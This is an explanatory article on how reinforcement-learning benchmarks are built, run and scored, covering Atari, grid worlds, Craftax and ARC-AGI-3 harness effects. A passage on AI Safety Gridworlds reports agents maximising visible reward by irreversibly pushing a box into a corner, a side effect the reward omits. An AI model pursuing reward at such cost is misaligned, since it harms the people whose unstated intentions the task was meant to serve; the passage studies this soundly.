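# Benchmarks for reinforcement learning: how to choose them, run them and judge what they show

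## What a reinforcement-learning benchmark consists of

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. The agent acts in an environment, a simulated or physical world that returns an observation and a number, the reward, after each action. Over many attempts, the agent changes its behavior to collect more reward. Researchers compare two methods by running both in the same environments under the same rules. They cannot count mistakes on a fixed set of examples, as they can with a program that learns to label photographs, because there is no list of correct answers. A benchmark is a set of environments and the rules for training, testing and scoring in them.

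Early environments were small, such as grid mazes or a cart with a pole to balance. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) describes a time when a large experiment had perhaps half a dozen state variables and ran for a few thousand episodes. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012; later papers usually cite the 2013 journal version) then gave researchers a common way to connect an agent to games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s home console. *OpenAI Gym* (Brockman, Cheung and colleagues, 2016) put those games, the old control problems, board games and simulated robots behind one software interface. *StarCraft II* (Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues, 2017) introduced a version of the full strategy game for learning agents. RLBench and Meta-World, two suites of simulated robot-arm tasks, date from 2019, and arms that act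 from camera images have since become a separate class of benchmark. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) listed 55 environments that could be used to test whether a policy copes with situations it did not train on.

### The decision problem underneath

The rule by which an agent chooses its actions is its policy, written $\pi$. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same state. A stochastic policy assigns probabilities to the actions, which has a practical use that Stapelberg and Malan (2020), in *A survey of benchmarking frameworks for reinforcement learning*, point out: it can break out of a loop of moves that leads nowhere. One run of a task, from its start to its end or time limit, is an episode. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode:

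$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} r_T$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward after the $t$-th action, $T$ is the number of actions in the episode, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. The return is the sum of the rewards when $\gamma = 1$, and a smaller $\gamma$ gives later rewards less weight than earlier ones.

The standard mathematical description of an environment is the Markov decision process. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, defines it by five items, here with $S$ for the states:

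$$\mathcal{M} = \langle S, A, \rho_0, R, P \rangle$$

- $S$ is the set of states the world can be in.
- $A$ is the set of actions open to the agent.
- $\rho_0$ is the distribution of start states: $\rho_0(s)$ is the probability that an episode begins in state $s$.
- $R(s,a)$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$.
- $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that the next state is $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$.

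"Markov" means that $P$ and $R$ depend only on the current state and action. An agent that sees the full state can therefore act optimally without memory.

In most interesting environments, the agent can't observe the full state. An opponent's army may be outside the camera view, and a single Atari frame doesn't show which way the ball is moving. The partially observable Markov decision process covers this by adding two items, a set of possible observations $\Omega$ and a function $O(o \mid s,a)$, the probability that the agent receives observation $o$ when it takes action $a$ in state $s$. The agent receives $o$ but never $s$. A policy based only on the current observation is then, in general, no longer optimal. The agent needs some memory of what it has seen, or a running estimate of which state it is in, so the benchmark tests memory even if its designers didn't intend it to.

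Stapelberg and Malan include the discount factor in their list, but Castro does not. Whether it is included determines what a reported score means.

### A corridor with one reward

Suppose an agent starts at the left end of a corridor of five squares and can step left or right. It receives a reward of 1 on reaching the right end, where the episode stops, and 0 for every other move. The direct route takes four moves, so with a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$ the reward is discounted three times and the return is $0.9^3 = 0.729$. An agent that steps back twice on the way needs eight moves and gets $0.9^7 = 0.478$. Training on the discounted return therefore favours the short route.

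Most papers report results without discounting, which would give both agents a score of 1. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) describes this practice for Atari, where agents maximize a discounted sum but researchers publish the undiscounted game score. A benchmark designer who cares about speed therefore has to build it into the environment. A time limit of six moves would give the slower agent 0, while a penalty of 0.05 per move would give the two agents 0.8 and 0.6.

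The mismatch can also reverse a comparison. In a longer corridor, the agent starts in the middle, with a reward of 1 four moves to the left and a reward of 1.5 eight moves to the right, either of which ends the episode. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the far reward is worth $1.5 \times 0.478 = 0.717$ and the near one 0.729, so a perfect learner goes left and the results table shows 1. At $\gamma = 0.95$ the far reward is worth 1.05 and the near one 0.86, so a perfect learner goes right and the table shows 1.5. The second learner scores higher, although both learned their own objectives perfectly.

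Patterson and colleagues treat a discount that is part of the agent as a hyperparameter, a setting that the researcher chooses before training, and conclude that it should not be used to compute the score. In their own maze, where the discount of 0.99 is part of the task, they report discounted returns. An agent that reaches the goal in 15 to 17 steps gets about 0.85. Castro asks authors to state both the discount they train with and the one they score with, which takes one line of text and removes the ambiguity.

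### The parts and what happens when one changes

For Kirk and colleagues, "a benchmark is the combination of an environment and an evaluation protocol". It pays to divide the protocol further. The original Atari experiments of Bellemare and colleagues show all the pieces:

| Part | Choice in the first Atari experiments |
|---|---|
| Environments | 55 games, 5 for tuning the methods and 50 for the test |
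| Interface | Screen images of 160 by 210 pixels (one method read the console's memory instead); 18 joystick actions; one decision every five frames |
| Training budget | 5,000 episodes per game, each of at most five minutes of play |
| Test procedure | 500 further episodes with learning switched off |
| Score | Average game score in the test episodes, averaged again over 30 trials |
| Baselines | Random actions; the best single fixed action; a fixed action with 5% random ones mixed in; a human beginner |

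Someone who changes any row has changed the question, even if the name of the benchmark stays the same.

Rewards are part of the environment, and StarCraft II shows how much their definition matters. Vinyals and colleagues offer two reward definitions for the game. One gives 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss at the end of the game. The other gives changes in the game's running score, which counts resources, upgrades, units and buildings. The running score gives a learner feedback every few seconds, but it correlates only "to some extent" with winning, so a high total may only reflect plentiful resources and a large army.

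The interface matters at least as much. Bellemare and colleagues also let search programs try out moves in the Atari emulator before committing to them. In the game Asterix, the better search method scored 290,700, while the best learning agent, which could not test moves first, scored 987. Planning with a perfect simulator and learning from experience are separate problems, so this is not a fair contest, and Bellemare and colleagues did not present it as one.

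The same issue has returned with language models. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World*, gave a coding agent the source code of several environments and had it write a policy as an ordinary program. The programs matched or beat conventional reinforcement learning with far less interaction. This result shows what is possible when the rules are readable, but not how well the same system would learn in a world whose rules it cannot read, so Zhang and colleagues also ran their agent without the source code.

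A benchmark's training budget can determine which algorithm scores higher. In the Atari shooting game Beam Rider, Machado and colleagues compared Sarsa($\lambda$), an older learning rule that they used with hand-designed image features, with DQN, which learns its own features with a neural network. After 10 million frames, Sarsa($\lambda$) scored 1,149 and DQN scored 694. After 200 million frames, about 38 days of play, DQN scored 5,701 and Sarsa($\lambda$) scored 2,232. Reporting the results at only one of these budgets would have been accurate but could have misled readers about how the algorithms compare.

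The unit of the budget matters too. Patterson and colleagues imagine one agent that spends 9,999 steps exploring during its first episode and another that reaches the goal by chance after 100. If the budget is counted in episodes, the first agent seems to learn in one try, despite those 9,999 steps. Machado and colleagues also object to the 5,000-episode budget in the table, because good players survive longer in many games, so agents that improve early receive more training data than the rest. They recommend counting frames instead.

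Test procedures have grown detailed. *Learning Multiple Timescales for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) follows the rules of OGBench, a benchmark in which the agent must reach specified goal states. In each environment, it runs 50 episodes on each of five tasks and averages the results over the last three training checkpoints, so each seed's score is based on 750 episodes. (A seed fixes the random choices of a training run, so each seed gives a separate run.) Experiments that read the simulator's state use eight seeds, and those that work from pixels use four. The side experiments that remove parts of the method use only the final checkpoint, so their scores measure something slightly different from those in the main table.

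Baselines get less attention than they deserve. A raw score of 600 in Asterix is hard to interpret without knowing that the human beginner scored 620 and that repeating the best single joystick action for the whole game scored 650. In Seaquest, the beginner scored 156, while a policy that mostly repeated one action scored 451. "Better than a human" would therefore be a weak claim in either game. In Tennis, the best policy tested, including the learned ones, was to do nothing, because an agent that never serves doesn't lose any points.

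The ideal baseline would be the best possible policy, but for most environments nobody knows what that is. In *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning via Stochastic Converse Optimality*, Ibrahim, Ouerdane and colleagues (2026) first choose a policy and its expected returns, then construct a system in which that policy is provably optimal. A score on such a system directly shows the distance from the optimum. The drawback is that the tasks are synthetic. *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality* (2026) applies the same idea and lists what another laboratory needs to repeat a result: the system's parameters, the length of an episode, the start-state distribution, the exact streams of random disturbances and the settings of every baseline.

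### Four things a score can measure

Final performance is the average return after learning ends. Sample efficiency is how little interaction a method needs to reach a given score. Brockman and colleagues suggest measuring it by counting episodes until the agent passes a threshold, such as 90% of what a very heavily trained agent achieves. They wanted researchers to report both measures, because a laboratory with enough computers can raise final performance without a better algorithm.

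Generalization asks about situations that were absent from training. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, built Procgen, 16 games whose levels come from an algorithm in practically unlimited supply, and defined two test procedures for the same games. To measure sample efficiency, the agent trains and plays on the full range of levels. To measure generalization, it trains on 500 levels and then faces the full range. Agents with small training sets did much better on the levels they knew, and it took as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap. Kirk and colleagues write that gap as

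$$\text{GenGap}(\pi) = R(\pi, \text{training levels}) - R(\pi, \text{test levels})$$

where $R$ is the expected return. The number is treacherous alone. A policy that presses buttons at random does equally badly everywhere and has a gap of about zero, so the test return has to stand next to it.

Robustness is the ability to keep performing under disturbance. Machado and colleagues made the Atari emulator repeat the agent's previous action with probability 0.25 at each frame. In Asterix, the score of the Brute, a program that memorizes good sequences of moves, fell from 6,909 to 308, while DQN's fell from 3,501 to 3,123. Both had also trained under the disturbance. A disturbance introduced only after training would be a harder test, and a paper that claims robustness should state which kind of test it ran.

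### Learning during the test

The first Atari experiments switched learning off for the test, but a benchmark can also let a method keep learning. *Gotta Learn Fast* (Nichol, Pfau and colleagues, 2018) does this with levels of the video game Sonic the Hedgehog. A method can train on 47 levels for any length of time. It then gets 1 million time steps on each of 11 test levels, learning as it plays, and its score is the average over all episodes in that period, including early failures. PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, scored 1,489 without prior training and 3,128 when it had first trained on the training levels. Human players averaged 7,438 after two hours of practice.

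In a zero-shot test, as Kirk and colleagues define it, the policy is tested on the new levels with no further training and no data from them, though it may adapt within a single episode if it has a memory. Zero-shot tests and tests that allow further training can lead to different conclusions about the same network. Nichol and colleagues found that zero-shot scores on Sonic hardly rose after the first few million steps of preparation, whereas the benefit for later learning kept growing until roughly 50 million. Anyone relying only on the zero-shot scores would have stopped the preparation far too early.

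When a method adapts at test time, the interactions it uses to adapt should count toward its budget. *METTA* (2026), on agents that adjust to new tasks, gives every method the same number of interactions and the same split between training and test tasks. The coding agents of Zhang and colleagues revise their programs after watching them play, but they do this during development, not at test time. Every step they learn from counts toward their development budget, and the finished program then plays on unseen seeds without a language model.

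## Using grid worlds to test one ability at a time

A grid world is an environment laid out like a chessboard. The agent occupies one square and usually moves to a neighbouring square at each step. The corridor in the previous section is a grid world with a single row. Years after agents learned to play Atari and StarCraft, researchers still build grid worlds, mainly because an experimenter can control almost everything in them.

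A small grid can be solved exactly. If there are few enough states to list, a program can start with $V(s) = 0$ for every state and repeat the update

$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') \Big]$$

until the numbers stop changing. $V(s)$ is then the best expected return from state $s$, and the best policy takes whichever action gives the maximum. A 10 by 10 grid with four moves needs only 400 small calculations per sweep, so the experimenter knows the best possible score before training any agent. Runs are cheap too, and a laptop can handle many seeds. The designer can also lengthen a corridor, or put more time between a clue and the decision that depends on it, and leave everything else alone. A low score on an Atari game could have a dozen causes, while a score that falls only when the corridor gets longer has far fewer.

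### Keys, doors and a diver

MiniGrid is a library of small rooms with walls, doors, keys, balls and lava. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues released it in 2018 and described it in *Minigrid & Miniworld* (2023). The agent can turn, step forward, pick things up, drop them and open doors. It sees only a block of seven by seven squares in front of it, and walls hide what is behind them, so many tasks require memory. In the DoorKey task, a locked door divides the room, and the agent has to find the key, unlock the door and walk to a green square. It receives nothing until it arrives, and then

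$$r = 1 - 0.9 \times \frac{\text{steps taken}}{\text{step limit}}$$

The 8 by 8 version has a limit of 640 steps. An agent that finishes in 40 steps scores 0.94, and one that needs 600 scores 0.16. The score therefore mixes success with speed. An average of 0.5 could come from an agent that is fast but fails about half the time, or from one that always succeeds but takes about 356 steps. A paper should therefore report the success rate as well.

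In most tasks, MiniGrid generates a new layout for each episode, as the platform game CoinRun does with its levels. By default, the agent observes an array of numeric codes, though a standard wrapper (code that sits between the agent and the environment) can convert it into an image.

*Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019) introduced bsuite, a set of 23 experiments, some on grids and some not, grouped under abilities such as memory, exploration and coping with noise. Each experiment varies one difficulty in steps. In one, the agent decides at the start whether to take an umbrella and learns only at the end whether it needed one, with random rewards in between. The experimenter lengthens the wait until the agent can no longer connect the decision to its result. The suite reports a separate score for each ability rather than a single total.

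Its best-known exploration task is Deep Sea, in which a diver starts in the top-left square of an $N$ by $N$ grid. At every step the diver sinks one row and moves one column to the left or right, so an episode lasts $N$ steps. A treasure worth 1 lies at the bottom right, and the diver reaches it only by moving right every time. Each move to the right subtracts $0.01/N$ from the return, so the best possible return is 0.99. Every other route gives a return of zero or slightly less.

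The designers also scrambled the controls. Which of the two buttons moves the agent right varies from square to square but stays the same across episodes. Without the scrambling, a policy that repeats one button, like the fixed-action baseline in the first Atari experiments, would collect the treasure every time.

A policy that presses buttons at random has an even chance of moving right in each row, so

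$$P(\text{treasure}) = 2^{-N}$$

At $N = 10$, a random policy finds the treasure in one episode out of 1,024 on average. At $N = 20$, it does so in one out of 1,048,576, so it has slightly less than a 1% chance of finding the treasure at least once in 10,000 episodes. A simple learner that mostly repeats the actions that have brought the most reward can do worse than random, because it learns from the small penalty to avoid moving right.

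An agent that keeps track of what it hasn't tried needs far fewer attempts. At $N = 20$ the diver can reach only 210 squares, with two buttons in each. Every episode can test at least one untried combination of square and button, so the agent can try them all within 420 episodes. Deep Sea measures the difference between 420 episodes and a million. A method that passes may not explore well elsewhere, because counting visits to individual squares is enough for Deep Sea, but exact screens rarely repeat in a richer game.

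### Hardness depends on the observation

Theorists have developed measures of how hard a small problem is for tabular learning, in which the agent keeps a separate estimate for every combination of state and action. Conserva, Sasso and Rauber (2025), in *On the Limits of Tabular Hardness Metrics for Deep RL*, asked whether these measures also predict how hard a problem is for a neural network.

One measure is the diameter, which is the expected number of steps the best policy needs to get from one state to another, for the pair of states where that number is largest. In Deep Sea it is less than $2N$, because the diver can finish one episode and steer straight to any square in the next. The diameter thus grows only in proportion to $N$, while the time a random policy needs doubles with every extra row.

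Another measure uses the suboptimality gap, the return an agent gives up by taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting perfectly afterwards:

$$\Delta(s,a) = V^*(s) - Q^*(s,a)$$

Here $V^*(s)$ is the best expected return from $s$, and $Q^*(s,a)$ is the best expected return if the first action is $a$. In the five-square corridor with a discount factor of 0.9, an agent on the second square has a best expected return of 0.81. If it steps back first, that falls to 0.656, so the gap is 0.154. Small gaps make a problem harder, because the agent needs more experience to tell a slightly worse action from the best one. The measure adds up the reciprocals of the gaps.

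To test these measures, Conserva and colleagues built Pharos, a library that lets the experimenter keep a world fixed and change only the observation, so an agent can receive the same grid as a short list of numbers or as an image. The researchers trained a tabular learner and DQN, and found that performance depended heavily on the form of the input, often more than on the tabular difficulty of the problem. The tabular measures gave some information about DQN's results but predicted them poorly on their own.

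A plausible reason for this is that the two learners store what they learn differently. An entry in a table gives the agent no information about any other entry, whereas a network can apply what it learns in one situation to others. Conserva and colleagues give the example of the Atari game Freeway, where an agent that learns to avoid cars in one lane can use that in the other lanes. But a network that works from pixels must also learn to find the cars, which the tabular measures don't account for. The study covers only one deep learning algorithm, so the size of the effect for others is uncertain. Even so, a claim to have "solved DoorKey" is incomplete unless the paper also states what the agent observed.

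### A hidden score for safety

All these tasks score the agent on the reward it trains with. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced eight small environments that separate the score from the reward. The agent receives a visible reward, while the experimenter scores it with a hidden performance function that represents what the designer wanted. In half of the environments, the reward and the performance function can differ.

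One of these has a box in the way. In the map below, # is a wall, A the agent, B the box and G the goal:

```
######
# A###
# B  #
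##   #
### G#
######
```

Each move costs 1 and the goal pays 50. The agent can push the box but can't pull it.

The shortest route begins with a step down, which pushes the box into the corner below. The agent then goes right twice and down twice, for a return of $50 - 5 = 45$. The box is now stuck, because the agent would have to stand inside a wall to push it out.

On the alternative route, the agent steps left, then down, and pushes the box right, to a position from which it could later push the box back. It then moves down, right twice and down again. This route takes seven moves and gives a return of 43.

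The first route earns 45 points of visible reward, 2 more than the second. The hidden function subtracts 10 points for a box left in a corner, which lowers the first route's score to 35 and leaves the second's at 43. Leike and colleagues trained two standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, and both learned to push the box into the corner.

It is fair to test an agent on damage that its reward doesn't cover, because people who write rewards for real tasks also leave things out. The environment tests whether a general method, such as a penalty for changes that can't be undone, makes up for the omission. The hidden function has to stay out of training, or it becomes just another reward. A pass is weaker evidence than a failure, because the eight maps are public and a programmer could write a rule about boxes and corners that passes this one and helps nowhere else.

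### Craftax mixes the abilities again

*Craftax* (Matthews and colleagues, 2024) is a grid world that tests many abilities at once. It combines a survival game with a dungeon that the agent explores level by level. The agent gets a reward the first time it unlocks each of 67 achievements in an episode, from collecting wood to defeating a final boss. An episode can last 100,000 steps. The game runs on graphics processors, which makes very long training practical. Matthews and colleagues ran PPO for a billion steps on a simpler version in under an hour, using a single graphics processor.

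*Lessons from reaching level 6 in Craftax* (Cornelisse, September 2026) describes a PPO agent with a memory that started with no prior knowledge and trained for 20 billion steps. The agent reached a return of 162, or 71% of the maximum. It made armour, learned to cast fireballs and fought its way down to the sixth dungeon level, two above the boss. Harder achievements give more reward, so a return of 71% doesn't mean that the agent unlocked 71% of the achievements. The best of the original PPO baselines reached about 15% of the maximum, but it trained for only one billion steps, so the difference doesn't show that Cornelisse's method is better.

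Cornelisse also measured how much of the game an agent can discover by luck. She ran a randomly initialized network, whose actions are close to uniformly random, for 1,000 episodes of at most 10,000 steps each. Across all episodes, it unlocked only 14 of the 67 achievements. Waking up, placing a plant and making a wooden pickaxe were easy to find, but it placed a stone in only about 1% of episodes and entered the dungeon in about 0.4%.

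She concludes that these 53 need some form of learning. That is probably right for most of them, but zero successes in 1,000 episodes is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.3%. Over 20 billion steps, a random policy would play at least two million episodes, enough to reach an achievement with a one-in-100,000 chance about 20 times. Craftax also helps the learner more than Deep Sea does, because early achievements pay a reward and bring later ones within reach, whereas the diver receives no positive reward until the end. An agent can therefore score well on Craftax and poorly on Deep Sea.

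### ARC-AGI-3 and its human yardstick

ARC-AGI-3, the best-known grid benchmark of 2026, differs from all of these because it tests systems that are already trained, mostly large language models. It measures how quickly they work out an unfamiliar game, so a high score is weak evidence of which reinforcement-learning algorithm learns best from scratch. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026), written by an entrant, describes agents that learn during the test only through the model's context and files of their own notes, without training any weights on the test games.

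*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) presents games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The agent has at most seven kinds of action: five keys, an undo and the selection of a cell. Nobody tells it the rules or the goal. The games contain no words or numbers, and each has several levels, with later levels combining what earlier ones taught. Because grids can be enumerated, the designers map the states reachable in a level and estimate how often random play would win. The limit is one in 10,000, except for opening levels, which serve as tutorials. Random play wins the first level of one public game once in 355 attempts.

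Ten members of the public tried each game, and a game qualified only if at least two of them completed it. "Humans can solve 100%" therefore means that at least two people solved each game, not that a typical person can solve them all.

The score compares the agent's action count on each level, $a_l$, with a human count, $h_l$:

$$S_l = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2$$

An agent that needs twice as many actions as the human gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Exploratory moves count, but thinking does not. An unfinished level scores 0. For a game with $n$ levels, of which the agent completes the first $k$, the score is

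$$E = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l\, S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right)$$

Later levels therefore count more. If an agent completes the first three of five levels, using twice the human number of actions on each, it scores $0.25 \times (1+2+3)/15$, or 10%. The benchmark score is the average over games. The printed formula allows up to 132% on a level, but the text beside it gives a maximum of 115%, so anyone who reimplements the score should check the official code.

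To set the human count for each level, the designers rank everyone who finished it by number of actions and use a player at or near the middle, such as the third-placed when four or five people finished. They first used the second-best player, but ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this made the count depend partly on luck, because on at least one level an early blind guess could put the minimum out of reach however well the person played afterwards.

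There are three test sets: 25 public games, 55 semi-private games for testing commercial models and 55 fully private games for the competition. Most academic work uses the public games because the others are not available for general research. *Schema* (2026), for instance, tests on all 25. Scores on the public games no longer show much about progress. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a self-reported score of 100% on them. In *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, Rodionov (2026) interprets his own result only as saturation of the public set, meaning that scores are too close to the maximum to separate methods. His model was newer than the games, and he had not tested it on hidden ones.

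ARC Prize described the public games as easier than the hidden ones in its *ARC-AGI-3* report, but as harder than the semi-private set in its later testing policy. A score on the public games can't substitute for a score on the non-public games.

### One model, two scores

A language model needs a harness, the software that passes it observations, keeps its notes and sends its actions. When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, ARC Prize gave every model the same short prompt and carried its written reply over to the next turn. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% on the semi-private set. GPT-5.5 later scored 0.43% on the same set, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize also reviewed 160 replays and reasoning traces. In one common failure, a model worked out what a single action did but built a false theory of the game around it.

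In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) offered another explanation for the low scores. The official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and brief notes but not the plans behind them. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, which is room for about 42 frames if each cell takes one character. As a result, the model repeatedly had to work out the same game from incomplete records.

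OpenAI changed both settings. Its harness kept the reasoning and summarized conversations that grew too long (compaction) instead of cutting them off. On the public set, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with a sixth as much output.

ARC Prize now reports results under two conditions. Its Standard harness gives every provider's model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter uses the provider's own memory features, such as retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives both results for the first model to approach the maximum. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures released with the competition results on December 4.

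| Date in 2026 | System | Test set | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Semi-private | Official launch setup | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Semi-private | Official | 7.8% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | Official | 13.3% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | OpenAI's own | 38.3% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |
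| December | Gemini 4 Argon | Semi-private | Standard | 49.8% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | Semi-private | Provider Adapter | 97.5% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | Semi-private | Standard | 81.2% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Semi-private | Standard | 70.3% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Semi-private | Provider Adapter | 100% |
| December | Tufa Labs (competition winner) | Fully private | Team's own, offline | 72.56% |

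Readers can easily compare the wrong pair of rows. Noqta's *ARC-AGI-3 2026* (2026) sets 7.8% beside 38.3% and attributes the whole difference to the harness, but the lower score comes from the semi-private set and the higher one from the public set. On the same games, the improvement was about threefold rather than fivefold. ARC Prize's *Results* can mislead in a similar way, because it gives one score per model without naming the harness. Its 97.46% for Gemini 4 Argon matches the Provider Adapter score, while its 7.78% for GPT-5.6 Sol dates from before ARC Prize offered two conditions. Anyone who plots these scores over time will mistake some of the effect of changing the harness for progress in the models.

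The competition's scores are also easy to misread. Frieder reports 75.56% on the "public leaderboard", more than the winner's 72.56%, but the final ranking used a separate private score. The games behind the public leaderboard are hidden, even though the leaderboard itself is public. Entrants also had to run offline, on one graphics card and within nine hours. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes these limits and separates the competition results from those of commercial models, which did not have them.

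OpenAI argues that the score that counts should come from a test run with the settings people use in practice. Its models learn to work with access to their earlier reasoning, and its products keep that reasoning, so a harness that deletes it doesn't test the models as people use them. The comparison with humans supports this argument, since human testers remember their thoughts between moves.

ARC Prize originally objected to harnesses because they can bring in human intelligence. It hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games and then tried them on the rest. With one harness, Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0.0% on another. This is good evidence against harnesses tuned to particular games, but much weaker evidence against retained reasoning, which contains no advice about any game. Comparability is a better argument for the Standard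 harness, because under the Provider Adapter two companies' models also differ in the memory software around them. ARC Prize now says that the two conditions are for answering different questions, and it publishes their results separately.

That seems the right outcome, because the choice can change which model ranks first. Under the Standard harness, Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by almost 11 points. In the ARC Prize results list, GPT-6.2 leads with 100% to Fable's 97.72%. Those figures are far above both models' Standard scores, so they presumably come from the Provider Adapter. The adapter score is more useful to a buyer who wants to know what a complete product can do. The Standard score is better for comparing models under equal conditions, and it still separates the leaders.

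Small differences deserve little weight under either condition because ARC Prize uses a single run. Repeating runs would be expensive. ARC Prize reports costs of about $17,000 to $48,000 per run at GPT-6 Astra's four highest reasoning settings. Nearly all of that money goes to the model that plays the games, since the games take as little compute to simulate as any grid world and run at 1,000 frames per second or more.

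## Using Atari and generated game levels to test breadth and generalization

Atari games test whether one method can cope with many problems that weren't designed for it, whereas a grid world isolates one ability. The Arcade Learning Environment is software built around Stella, an open-source Atari emulator. It passes joystick moves to the game, returns the screen, and turns changes in the score into rewards. Bellemare and colleagues chose these games because they are varied, hard enough to interest people, and written by outsiders, so researchers could not shape the tasks to suit their methods. The games also need little computing power. The console has only 128 bytes of working memory, and the emulator could already produce up to 6,000 frames per second, 100 times the normal speed.

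Bellemare and colleagues tuned their methods on five games and tested them on 50 others, drawn at random from 123 that met their conditions. Keeping the two sets separate proved useful because one method, which tried to pick out objects on the screen, did reasonably well on the tuning games and much worse on the test games. The agent still trained on each test game before being scored on it, so the split tested whether the designers' settings worked on new games, not whether a trained agent could play a game it had never seen.

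### One method for 49 games

The Atari environment became the standard test after *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015) presented the deep Q-network, or DQN. This neural network takes in screen images and estimates the discounted return that would follow each joystick action. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate. It also stores past experience and trains on random samples of it, which makes learning more stable than training on each frame as it arrives.

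Mnih and colleagues trained DQN on 49 Atari games, using the same network design, learning algorithm and hyperparameters for each. DQN beat the best earlier learning methods on 43 of them. On 29, it reached more than 75% of a professional games tester's score, which was their threshold for human level.

"Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning" trained a separate network from scratch for each of its 49 games, so its results show the breadth of the learning method, not of any single network. Its hyperparameters came from an informal search on five games that also counted toward the 49. This separated tuning from testing less strictly than the split in the first Atari experiments.

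### What one screen leaves out

A single Atari frame doesn't show which way a ball is moving, and it can also leave out objects. The console could draw only a few moving objects at once, so programmers drew some on even frames and others on odd ones. On an old television these objects flickered, but an agent that sees only one frame may miss an enemy altogether.

DQN takes the brighter value of each pixel from two successive frames, so that flickering objects stay visible. It gives the network the four most recent of the resulting images together, which makes motion visible. These four images cover about a quarter of a second, so the network has no information about earlier events that left no trace on the screen. Bellemare and colleagues found that fully predicting the paddle in Atari's Pong requires the last 18 actions, and DQN's input contains no actions.

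Castro therefore classes the Atari games as partially observable and treats the stack of images as a partial remedy. In his experiments, changing the number of images had a large effect on DQN's scores. He points out that DQN also receives only part of the reward information. During training, it counts every gain as 1 and every loss as −1, so that the same learning rate can work in games with very different scoring. The agent therefore can't distinguish a gain of 1 point from a gain of 1,000, although the published score uses the full point values.

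### Scoring against a person

Points in Breakout and points in Pong have nothing in common, so researchers convert them to a scale on which random play is 0% and a human tester is 100%:

$$\text{human-normalized score} = 100\% \times \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}$$

*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) lists the scores of the random policy, the tester and DQN for all 49 games. Three of them show how differently the formula can behave:

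| Game | Random | Human | DQN | DQN, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.7 | 31.8 | 401.2 | 1,327% |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 4,366.7 | 0 | 0% |
| Video Pinball | 16,256.9 | 17,297.6 | 42,684.1 | 2,539% |

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. DQN's normalized score is $(401.2 - 1.7)/(31.8 - 1.7) = 399.5/30.1$, or about 13.27 times the tester's margin over random play. In Montezuma's Revenge, points are rare and come only after a long series of correct moves. DQN scored none, so its normalized score is $0/4{,}366.7 = 0$.

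DQN scored 0% in Montezuma's Revenge, but its mean over that game and Breakout is 664%, high enough to suggest mastery of both. Its mean over all 49 games is 241%, with 47% of the total coming from Video Pinball, Boxing and Breakout. Without them, the mean is 136%. Matching the tester in Montezuma's Revenge would have raised the overall mean by only two percentage points. Scoring 2.4% more points in Video Pinball, where the tester hardly did better than random play, would have raised it just as much. The median, 93.5%, is less sensitive to huge scores, but it would not have changed if DQN had reached 50% in Montezuma's Revenge.

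This problem predates DQN. In the first Atari experiments, one method looked far better than the others on average, entirely because of its score in the game Zaxxon.

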